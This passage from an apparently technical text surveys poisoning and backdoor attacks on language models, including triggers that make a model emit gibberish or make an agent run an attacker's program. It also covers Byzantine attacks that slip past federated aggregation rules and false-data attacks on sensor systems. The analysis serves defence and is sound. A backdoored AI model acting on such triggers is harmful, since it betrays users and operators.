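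The estimate is uncertain because Graf and colleagues did not post comments on live websites, where spam protection might block many of them, and because commercial developers may use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

### The 250-document study

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner controlled a fixed percentage of the training corpus, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so this assumption made larger models look harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then.

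The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on 12 to 260 billion tokens of text, or about 20 per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

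The researchers designed the backdoor to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

Their measure was perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, where the model gives the i-th token the probability pᵢ, it is

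exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The table compares this attack with one in which the attacker controls 0.1% of the corpus. The perplexity figures are approximate values from Anthropic's published charts. The last row adds Vassilev and colleagues' example of a much larger model.

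| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 155,000 |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | Outside the study | 6.5 million |

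The poisoned share falls by a factor of 22 from the first row to the fourth, but the effect doesn't shrink. It was weakest in the smallest model, where the poisoned share was largest. Changing the amount of clean text alone also made little difference. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor took hold after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the researchers halved or doubled the corpus.

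This is consistent with Kearns and Li, whose limit on the damage depends on the adversary's share of the data. Their limit concerns errors over all cases, and a backdoor hardly affects that total because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. Among the documents that contain it, the attacker's share is close to 100% however large the corpus is, so more clean text adds almost no evidence about how to respond to the trigger. Souly and colleagues point to another likely reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

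They also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, 250 short pages might do more harm than one very long page.

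### Poisoning during fine-tuning

After pretraining, the first training on web text, developers fine-tune a model on smaller datasets to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many had to be poisoned to produce this behavior.

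This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers diluted the poison only with irrelevant data, all of it harmless requests. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request that the model should refuse, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned however much clean data they added.

A test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, avoided this problem by using the same kind of question for clean and poisoned examples. Once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the model answered in German after the trigger more than 80% of the time. This was true for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so 90 poisoned examples were enough whether they made up 9% of the data or 0.09%.

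However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. When the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the tendency to use German faded slowly. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed the backdoor. Examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Between 50 and 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. But a developer can only write such examples after guessing what the attacker wants the model to do.

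### A budget counted in documents

For backdoors, an adversary model should therefore state the attacker's limit as a number of documents rather than a percentage of the corpus. A larger corpus may help the attacker, because it includes more pages where text could have been planted. A percentage limit might lead the flood service's supplier to think that adding clean text would make its model safer.

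The important quantity is then the chance q that a planted document reaches the corpus. An attacker who needs n documents in the corpus has to plant about n/q. At Carlini and colleagues' rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a Wikipedia snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. Graf and colleagues estimate that a commenter would have to try 100,000 to 1 million web pages, but most of those pages have no comment section, and software can skip them. On pages with comments, about 4% of attempts succeed, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take about 6,300 comments. An operator who thinks an attacker could post 100,000 comments should plan for about 4,000 poisoned documents.

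These calculations make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish, which a quality filter might well reject. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims but removed gibberish attacks, so the 250-document attack is also one of the easiest to filter out.

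If an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the attacker's budget should still be measured as a percentage of the training data, because clean text then competes directly with the poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, studies how a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share rises.

### More harmful behaviours

Gibberish output is annoying but rarely dangerous. When Anthropic announced the 250-document study, it said the result might not hold for more harmful behaviours or larger models. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

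Several of these experiments tested agents, which are models that use software tools. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned agents on data that included poisoned examples of tool use. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. *SilentCall* (2026) needed more poisoned examples to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden tool calls. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned examples also could not outnumber the clean ones, because the model would then misbehave without the trigger and reveal the attack.

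Both of these attackers could reach the fine-tuning data, which is much harder than putting text on the web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining corpus. They tried to get an agent that types commands on a user's computer to download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them further on clean data in three stages: example answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results.

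In one version, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in an innocent request. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, and almost never did so without the trigger. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read, the figure was 10.5%. Counting 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who has many chances, but 92.7% on this measure is compatible with a success rate of only 8% on a single try.

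A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document study. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked for 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues didn't test so few documents with the file-path trigger, which might need fewer than the rare string does. Their results show that web poisoning can produce a dangerous agent, but not that a few hundred pages are enough.

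### Larger models and later training

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The results on how model size affects vulnerability are also mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

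Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data reduced the effect of poisoned pretraining data more in their largest model than in their smallest. They planted opinions, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, pretrained models of every size chose the attacker's favourite 18 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Fine-tuning reduced this difference to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest.

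The difference may come from the trigger. Graf and colleagues' models showed the planted preference on ordinary questions, so clean fine-tuning, which also consists of ordinary questions, could correct the preference. Hu and colleagues' clean training probably contained nothing that contradicted the planted rule. They also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose achieved the 92.7%, while imitation conversations demonstrating the behaviour achieved only 3.2%. A filter that searches web text for planted conversations would therefore miss the more effective attack.

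Fine-tuning is not a reliable way to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus. It worked for Souly and colleagues, whose clean examples contradicted the planted behaviour, but failed for Hu and colleagues, whose clean examples apparently didn't. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell which of these cases applies.

### Fine-tuning data from several suppliers

Developers often buy the data for different stages of fine-tuning from different companies. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker corrupts the data for more than one stage. The experiments used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests containing a certain phrase.

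The first stage used 24,500 example answers, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.4% of all the data in that stage) gave the attacker a success rate above 90%. Training on clean preference data, in which people had marked the better of two answers, then reduced the success rate to almost zero.

The backdoor remained in a weakened form. In tests on the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data had to corrupt 2% of it to succeed every time. If the attacker had also poisoned about 22 of the earlier refusals, corrupting 1% of the preference data was enough for nearly the same result. In another common method, developers use the preference data to train a scoring model, and then train the language model to get high scores. With this method, poisoning either 5% of the preference data or 2% of the refusals achieved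 little, but poisoning both worked.

Suppose the flood service fine-tunes its language model on example warnings from one company and preference data from another. It could test each company's data separately, find no backdoor in either, and still end up with a backdoored model after training on both. Its adversary model should therefore allow for one attacker who corrupts both companies' data, unless the service has good reason to think the companies are independent.

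An honest supplier can unknowingly help an attacker by contributing clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own. Adding clean examples of the same task in the same format made the backdoor reliable. Suppose a few poisoned examples contain a certain phrase and always advise against a flood warning. From these alone, a model can't tell whether to advise against warnings always or only when the phrase appears. Clean examples, which lack the phrase and often recommend a warning, show it that the phrase makes the difference.

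## Malicious participants in shared training

An attacker who poisons web text has to get it past the developer's filters, and the developer still runs the training. In federated learning, each participant does part of the training, and the server that combines the results has no access to the data used to produce them.

### How a training round works

Federated learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the model's current parameters, θ, to some or all of the participants.
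2. Each of them trains the model on its own data, which changes the parameters to θₖ for participant k.
3. The participant returns only the difference, uₖ = θₖ − θ, called its update.
4. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, adds the result to θ and starts the next round.

The usual rule, federated averaging, takes a weighted mean:

new θ = θ + Σ wₖuₖ

Here wₖ is participant k's share of the data used in that round. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In cross-device learning, the participants are thousands to billions of phones or other devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. In cross-silo learning, up to about a hundred organisations take part in every round. The flood service, with its ten agencies, is a cross-silo system.

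### False data and false updates

A participant who falsifies its records but trains honestly can only send updates that some set of records would produce. For example, Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient of that output with respect to either number is 0 or 1, whatever the records contain. A participant who controls the update itself can report a gradient of 1,000. This attacker also receives the current model whenever the server picks it to take part, so it can adapt the attack from round to round.

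The difference between an attacker who contributes data and one who manipulates the parameters directly can be small in practice. In experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues, a data contributor designed records that made ordinary training move the parameters in nearly the same direction as direct manipulation would have.

Participants use federated learning to keep their data private, so the server can't inspect their records. It can't count them either, so a dishonest agency could gain weight in the mean by claiming more records than it has. Because updates can also reveal something about the data, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Most defences require comparing individual updates, which the server then can't do. Four of nine industrial platforms listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the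 Wild* use secure aggregation.

### How one participant can control an average

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, because of a fault or an attack. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine participant can dictate the result of any weighted average. If participant n wants the result to be U, it sends

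uₙ = (U − w₁u₁ − … − wₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / wₙ

A malicious participant can cancel out the honest updates and leave U, the mean update it wants. Suppose one parameter of a shared flood model sets how strongly rain raises the forecast, and nine honest agencies' updates to it add up to 9. If all ten agencies have equal weight, the tenth can send −19, which makes the mean −1. The update then weakens the effect of rain on the forecast when it should have strengthened it.

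The attacker has to know the other updates to make the combined update exactly U, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. An attacker without this knowledge can still ruin the model by sending an update with enormous values. Changing the weight the server gives each update doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero, and the server would have to know who the attacker is to set it to zero.

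### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem by taking the median of the participants' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also handles one parameter at a time. It drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious participants the server plans for.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. A simpler idea would be to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding participants can defeat it. One sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all updates towards it, and the other sends that average, which the rule then picks. Krum ignores distant updates. If there are n updates and at most f are malicious, it works as follows:

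1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours to get the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the others.

The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. With ten agencies and f = 2, each update has six neighbours. At most one of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so to get a low score it must lie close to at least five honest updates.

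Suppose eight honest agencies send values for the rain parameter that average 1.0 (0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3), and two malicious agencies each send −10.

| Rule | Result | Calculation | Malicious agencies it can tolerate out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | Sum of −12 divided by 10 | 0 |
| Median | 0.95 | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth values, 0.9 and 1.0 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 2 | 0.92 | Drops both −10s, 1.2 and 1.3 | 4, if m = 4 |
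| Krum, f = 2 | 1.0 | Score of 0.19, against 592 for −10 | 3 |

Krum does best here, but it discards most of what the honest participants have learned. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. With no attack, accuracy was 86.6% with the mean and the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median and only 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several well-placed updates, reached 86.2%.

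Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum for its accuracy long before anyone had proved it robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already changed one step of Multi-Krum so that it tolerates any minority of malicious participants. With ten agencies, the changed version tolerates up to four malicious ones instead of three.

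These guarantees depend on conditions that real training may not meet. According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the best-known guarantees for the median and trimmed mean assume a strongly convex objective, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such objectives.

Krum's guarantee requires honest updates to agree closely. In Blanchard and colleagues' analysis, each honest update is a noisy estimate of the gradient, which gives the direction training should follow. With ten agencies and f = 2, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. In the example above it is about a fifth, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Participants can halve the noise by computing each update from four times as many records. But the gradient usually shrinks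 as a model approaches its best performance, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

### Small deviations that look honest

All of these rules protect against outliers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack on them in which the malicious participants agree on a shift in each parameter that is small enough to keep their values within the range of the honest ones.

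If the two malicious agencies in the example send 0.85 instead of −10, their value is closer to the honest average than half of the honest values are. The mean becomes 0.97, and the median and trimmed mean are both 0.95. Krum picks 0.85 because the two malicious updates are identical, and the zero distance between them lowers the score of each to 0.0725, just below the best honest update's 0.075.

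An error of 0.15 in one parameter does little harm, but a model may have millions of parameters, and the attackers can push all of them the wrong way in every round, while honest deviations are mostly random and tend to cancel out. The number of parameters also makes an update's distance from the average misleading. Even an honest update is somewhat off in every parameter, and these errors add up to a large distance. A malicious update with a smaller shift in each parameter can therefore be closer to the average than any honest one.

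Attackers who control enough participants don't need to see anyone else's data, because they can estimate the range of honest updates from their own data. Baruch and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with 51 participants, about a fifth of them malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was 59.6%. The attack cut this by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Under Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, it cut accuracy by 52%. When only 5% of participants were malicious, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

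Plain averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift. A server still can't rely on it, since one crude update is enough to ruin the average. In another experiment, the attackers planted a backdoor triggered by a bright patch in the corner of a picture. On CIFAR10, it worked on more than 80% of marked pictures under each of the three robust rules and on 7% under averaging. With stronger settings on a set of handwritten digits, however, it worked every time under averaging.

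Disagreement among honest participants lets attackers make larger changes. Baruch and colleagues tested this by shifting every participant's parameters by one standard deviation of the honest values. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on the handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 20.9% on the CIFAR10 photographs. They explain that participants soon agree on how to recognise digits, so one standard deviation is a small change for that task, but they disagree more about photographs.

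Those participants all drew their data from the same pool, but real participants, such as a mountain agency and a coastal one, differ much more. If the honest values for the rain parameter were twice as spread out, from 0.4 to 1.6, two malicious agencies could send 0.7 and Krum would still select their value. A stricter rule might exclude them, but it would also exclude honest agencies with unusual rivers, as the filter that compares agencies' archives would.

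### How many malicious participants are realistic?

Attacks like this one need a sizeable share of the participants to be malicious, and researchers disagree about whether an attacker could achieve that. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy usually simulated 50 to 100 participants, with 20–50% of them malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the ceiling much lower, at 0.1% for attackers who falsify data and 0.01% for those who control updates. They based these figures on surveys and discussions with experts. The figures are informed judgements, since nobody has counted real attackers.

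The main argument for assuming a low ceiling on the share of malicious participants is cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker would pay about $25 for each phone and then have to modify it. For an app with a billion users, controlling 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million, and controlling 25% would cost over $6 billion. Renting or building a network of hacked phones may be cheaper, but the attacker has to hide it from security software and hire engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Such a team could probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.

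Random selection also weakens the attack. In the largest simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants are malicious, the chance that a round includes one is about 0.5%, so only two or three rounds would include one on average.

Norm-bounding, which scales down any update longer than a set limit, needed the least computation of the simple defences that kept losses mostly below 1% in their experiments. It worked about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. The researchers also ran 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of participants controlled their updates, ten times the ceiling. There was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and a loss of less than 5% with norm-bounding.

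Their case is weaker for plain averaging. They report a ten-point loss on the handwriting task, but elsewhere in the paper they give it as only about two points. They also score each run by the model's highest accuracy in any round, even though they say the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one participant who controls its update. The score therefore partly measures how much the model had learned before then. An operator who tests and stores every version could go back to a good one, but couldn't safely continue training. This matters because most federated learning platforms use plain averaging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 platforms, of which only three offer a robust rule.

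Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that the two sides have different systems in mind. (Houmansadr also worked on the study that proposed the ceilings.) Apps such as Google's keyboard are well protected, so an attacker has to take over real phones and is unlikely to control 1% of participants. On a less secure platform, one computer can imitate many phones, and fake participants could exceed 10%. Cameras and Wi-Fi routers fall in between, because criminals sell access to ones they have already hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. They sensibly advise operators who can't to fix this before using federated learning, but those who ignore the advice remain exposed to attack.

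Measurements from 2026 support some of the objections to earlier attack studies. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* considers an attack that needs four malicious participants in nearly every round. The server picks 10 of 100 participants at random each round, so the attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100.

The same paper tested six backdoor attacks under plain averaging with 1–10% of participants malicious, uneven data and unreliable connections. The attacks were much less dependable than in idealised tests. On one dataset of tabular records, three had little success while another kept working. Adding malicious participants didn't always make an attack more successful, and one attack reached a high success rate only when it also severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. But several attacks still succeeded often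 on images and text. These results don't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied only attacks on overall accuracy, but they do mean that those reassuring findings don't extend to backdoors.

*XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 participants, of whom the server picked 1% each round. Its attack, which doesn't require collusion, did more damage as the share of malicious participants rose from 1% to 30%. Even 1% is a hundred times the proposed ceiling for attackers who control updates, so this result doesn't contradict the ceiling.

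These percentages don't help the flood service much, because one dishonest agency is already 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on updates impractical among organisations, because organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. This argument is more convincing for banks than for a small river agency with one part-time technician. The flood service should probably plan for at least one malicious agency, and for more if several agencies share a contractor.

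### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on examples that they don't want to share. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed that malicious participants can make the combined model less safe just by training on examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. The attack reduced the combined model's safety rate by up to 70%, and the best of six existing defences restored only 4 percentage points.

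Ye and colleagues think the defences failed because malicious updates look like honest ones. Both teach the model to answer questions in detail, but the malicious updates train it on harmful questions. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that false data was harmless when organisations train a model together, but they measured only accuracy, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests without getting worse at anything else.

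In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of malicious participants in a group of ten that fine-tuned Llama 3.1. In one set of experiments, the model's safety score fell from 90.8 with no malicious participants to 60.8 with two and 51.7 with three. Its score on a test of general usefulness rose slightly, so that test would not have revealed the attack. With three malicious participants, the trimmed mean left the safety score at 51.5 and Multi-Krum raised it only to 60.2.

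This was an unfair test of the robust rules, because the server picked only three participants per round. Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one malicious participant. When three of ten participants are malicious, random selection gives them a majority in about 18% of rounds, and a rule that only compares updates can't be expected to work in those rounds. The experiments show that picking few participants from a small group is dangerous, but they show little about how the rules would do if all ten took part. They also don't show what a single malicious participant could achieve, since the smallest number tested was two.

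Tao and colleagues' own defence uses a small classifier to give suspicious updates less weight. With three malicious participants, its three versions brought the safety score to between 84.4 and 91.9. The classifier learned from simulated honest and malicious updates, and the malicious ones used the same kinds of harmful data as the test attacks. An attacker who knew the classifier might find harmful updates that it accepts, much as Baruch and colleagues did with Krum. The defence also assumes that participants start from the same random settings as the simulation, and operators may have to retrain it for each new base model.

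Ye and colleagues instead have the server repair the combined model after shared training ends by fine-tuning it on safe answers. This raised safety by up to 69 percentage points, in some cases above the level of a model trained without attackers. The server's operator doesn't have to identify the malicious participants, but does have to know what needs repair. The flood service could restore its model's refusals this way, but it would be unlikely to correct a planted tendency to understate floods on one tributary unless it already suspected one.

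## False inputs to systems that combine sensors

Even a model trained on uncorrupted data can give wrong answers if someone falsifies its inputs. Engineers often add a second sensor for protection because an attacker who can falsify one sensor's input probably can't falsify both. Whether this works depends on how the system combines the sensors' data and on what the sensors have in common.

### False readings that pass a consistency check

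Sensors often measure different but related quantities. In a power grid, for example, meters measure the power that flows along lines and enters at junctions, and a control centre works out the state of the whole grid from their readings. If the relationship is linear, it has the form

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that make up the state, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H specifies how much each part of the state affects each reading.

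The control centre computes x̂, the state that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings expected for that state. A residual above some threshold means at least one reading is probably bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this check. The attacker picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. This moves the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

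(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before the attack, so the alarm is no more likely to go off. The false readings are as consistent with each other as the original ones were, but they correspond to a different state of the grid.

Grid engineers already knew that several bad readings can agree with one another, and they had methods for finding such groups. But as Liu and colleagues pointed out, all of these methods first use the residual to detect whether anything is wrong.

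A small case shows what the check can and can't do. Suppose the flood service has gauges at two places on the river, and a third instrument that measures the difference in height between them. The true levels are 5 and 3 metres, so the third instrument reads 2. Apart from small errors, honest readings satisfy z₁ − z₂ − z₃ = 0. The best-fitting levels are

x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3

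| What the attacker does | Three readings (m) | Estimated levels (m) | Size of each residual (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 3, 2 | 5 and 3 | 0 |
| Lowers level 1 by 1 m | 4, 3, 2 | 4.33 and 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Lowers level 1 and the difference by 1 m | 4, 3, 1 | 4 and 3 | 0 |
| Lowers both levels by 1 m | 4, 2, 2 | 4 and 2 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only one reading, the service can detect an error but can't tell which instrument it came from. The readings 4, 3 and 2 would also result if gauge 2 or the difference instrument read a metre too high. An old remedy in power grids is to discard the reading with the largest residual, but that doesn't help here because all three residuals are the same size.

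The check can also miss a small change to one reading. If ordinary measurement errors are typically 10 cm and the service accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the alarm goes off when z₁ − z₂ − z₃ is more than about 34 cm from zero. An attacker who lowers gauge 1's reading by 20 cm would escape detection about four times in five.

An attacker who controls any two of the three instruments can change their readings by matching amounts without being detected. In general, when a system estimates n quantities from m readings, control of any m − n + 1 readings is always enough for an undetected attack, which here is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The possible errors are still limited, because an attacker who controls both gauges but not the difference instrument can only raise or lower both levels by the same amount without being detected.

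In large networks the attacker may need far fewer than m − n + 1 readings. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. The formula would require more than 820 of those meters, but an attacker free to choose the meters needed only 4 to cause some hidden error, and usually 10 to cause a chosen error in one chosen part of the state. An attacker who instead had a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding any hidden attack in this grid, and only a 10% chance in one with 118 junctions.

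The attacker doesn't need to see any honest readings, because a depends only on H and c. A fixed-set adversary who knows H is therefore already a threat. Power companies usually keep H secret, but Liu and colleagues note that attackers might reconstruct it from commercial maps or satellite photos. H would also make a poor secret by the standard discussed earlier, since a company can't rearrange its power lines after a leak. However, the simulations used a linear approximation of power flow, so the same attack on a more exact model might leave a visible residual.

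The same algebra suggests a defence based on protecting enough readings to determine the state on their own. A hidden attack must leave every protected reading unchanged. With that many readings protected, this is true only when c is zero, so no hidden attack is possible. The flood service could therefore protect any two of its three instruments, and the operator of the 300-junction grid could protect about 300 well-chosen meters.

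### When the true state can be recovered

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) showed in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that a system can recover the true state when q of its sensors may report anything if and only if the state is still determined after any 2q sensors are removed. For readings taken at a single moment, Hx must have more than 2q nonzero entries for every nonzero x.

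Recovering the state despite q corrupted sensors requires the state to remain determined after the removal of any 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ only in the readings of 2q sensors. An attacker can make half of those sensors match the second state while the other half still match the first. The data then fit either state equally well, with a different set of q sensors assumed false in each case. Detecting that sensors are corrupted, without recovering the state, only requires the state to remain determined after the removal of any q.

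Any two of the flood service's three instruments determine both levels, so the service can detect one false reading. It can't correct that reading, because one instrument alone doesn't determine both levels.

A fourth instrument can solve this if it measures the right quantity, such as the average of the two levels, which is 4 metres here. If gauge 1 falsely reads 4, the readings are 4, 3, 2 and 4. If only one instrument is wrong, it must be gauge 1, and the levels must be 5 and 3. A spare gauge next to gauge 1 would be less useful. It would resolve conflicting readings of level 1, but if the readings from gauge 2 and the difference instrument conflicted, the service still couldn't tell which was wrong.

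If the state changes by a known rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), the service can use a series of readings over time in place of extra sensors, since a gauge downstream may eventually register what happened upstream. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all linear systems, n rounds of readings are enough to correct the errors if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, such as one of three or five of twelve. Further rounds do not raise this limit.

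"Almost all" excludes special cases, and real networks are often special cases. For instance, if two tributaries never exchange water, a gauge on one may provide no information about the other. The proof also assumes that the service knows A exactly, that honest readings have no errors, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with computing an estimate.

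Checking the condition for a particular system is hard. The obvious method tests every subset of sensors, which means 4,096 subsets for 12 sensors and a 338-digit number of subsets for 1,122 meters. A much faster method is unlikely to exist. Recovering the state is also hard in general, because it requires finding the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain the data.

A quicker method minimises the total size of the unexplained parts of the readings, rather than the number of sensors that have them, but it needs a stricter condition. For every possible change of state, the sizes of any q sensors' responses must add up to less than those of the rest. The four river instruments don't meet this condition because, if one level rises by a metre and the other falls by a metre, the difference instrument moves by 2 metres, as much as the other three together.

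### How one sensor can dominate a neural network

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, or with radar. Many of their neural networks have no residual check. They turn each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that summarise the data, and then mix the features:

cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ + Σ vᵢⱼbⱼ

Here the aⱼ are camera features, the bⱼ are LiDAR features, and w and v are weights learned in training. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example of this kind to explain why a second sensor may not help. If an attacker changes the camera feature a₁ by Δ, each fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The LiDAR features are still correct, but this step does not cancel the change. As with a mean, one false input can outweigh the others if it is large enough.

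Early experiments found some benefit from combining sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested several versions of one object detector on 202 street scenes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Without an attack, the camera-only version scored 0.322, the LiDAR-only version 0.238, and the two versions using both sensors 0.361 and 0.350. When they attacked one sensor, the combined detectors were usually more accurate than a detector using only that sensor.

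The researchers then tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Training the better combined detector on altered images cut its score on ordinary scenes from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the LiDAR, perhaps because the network came to rely more on LiDAR. Training on attacks against both sensors helped only a little.

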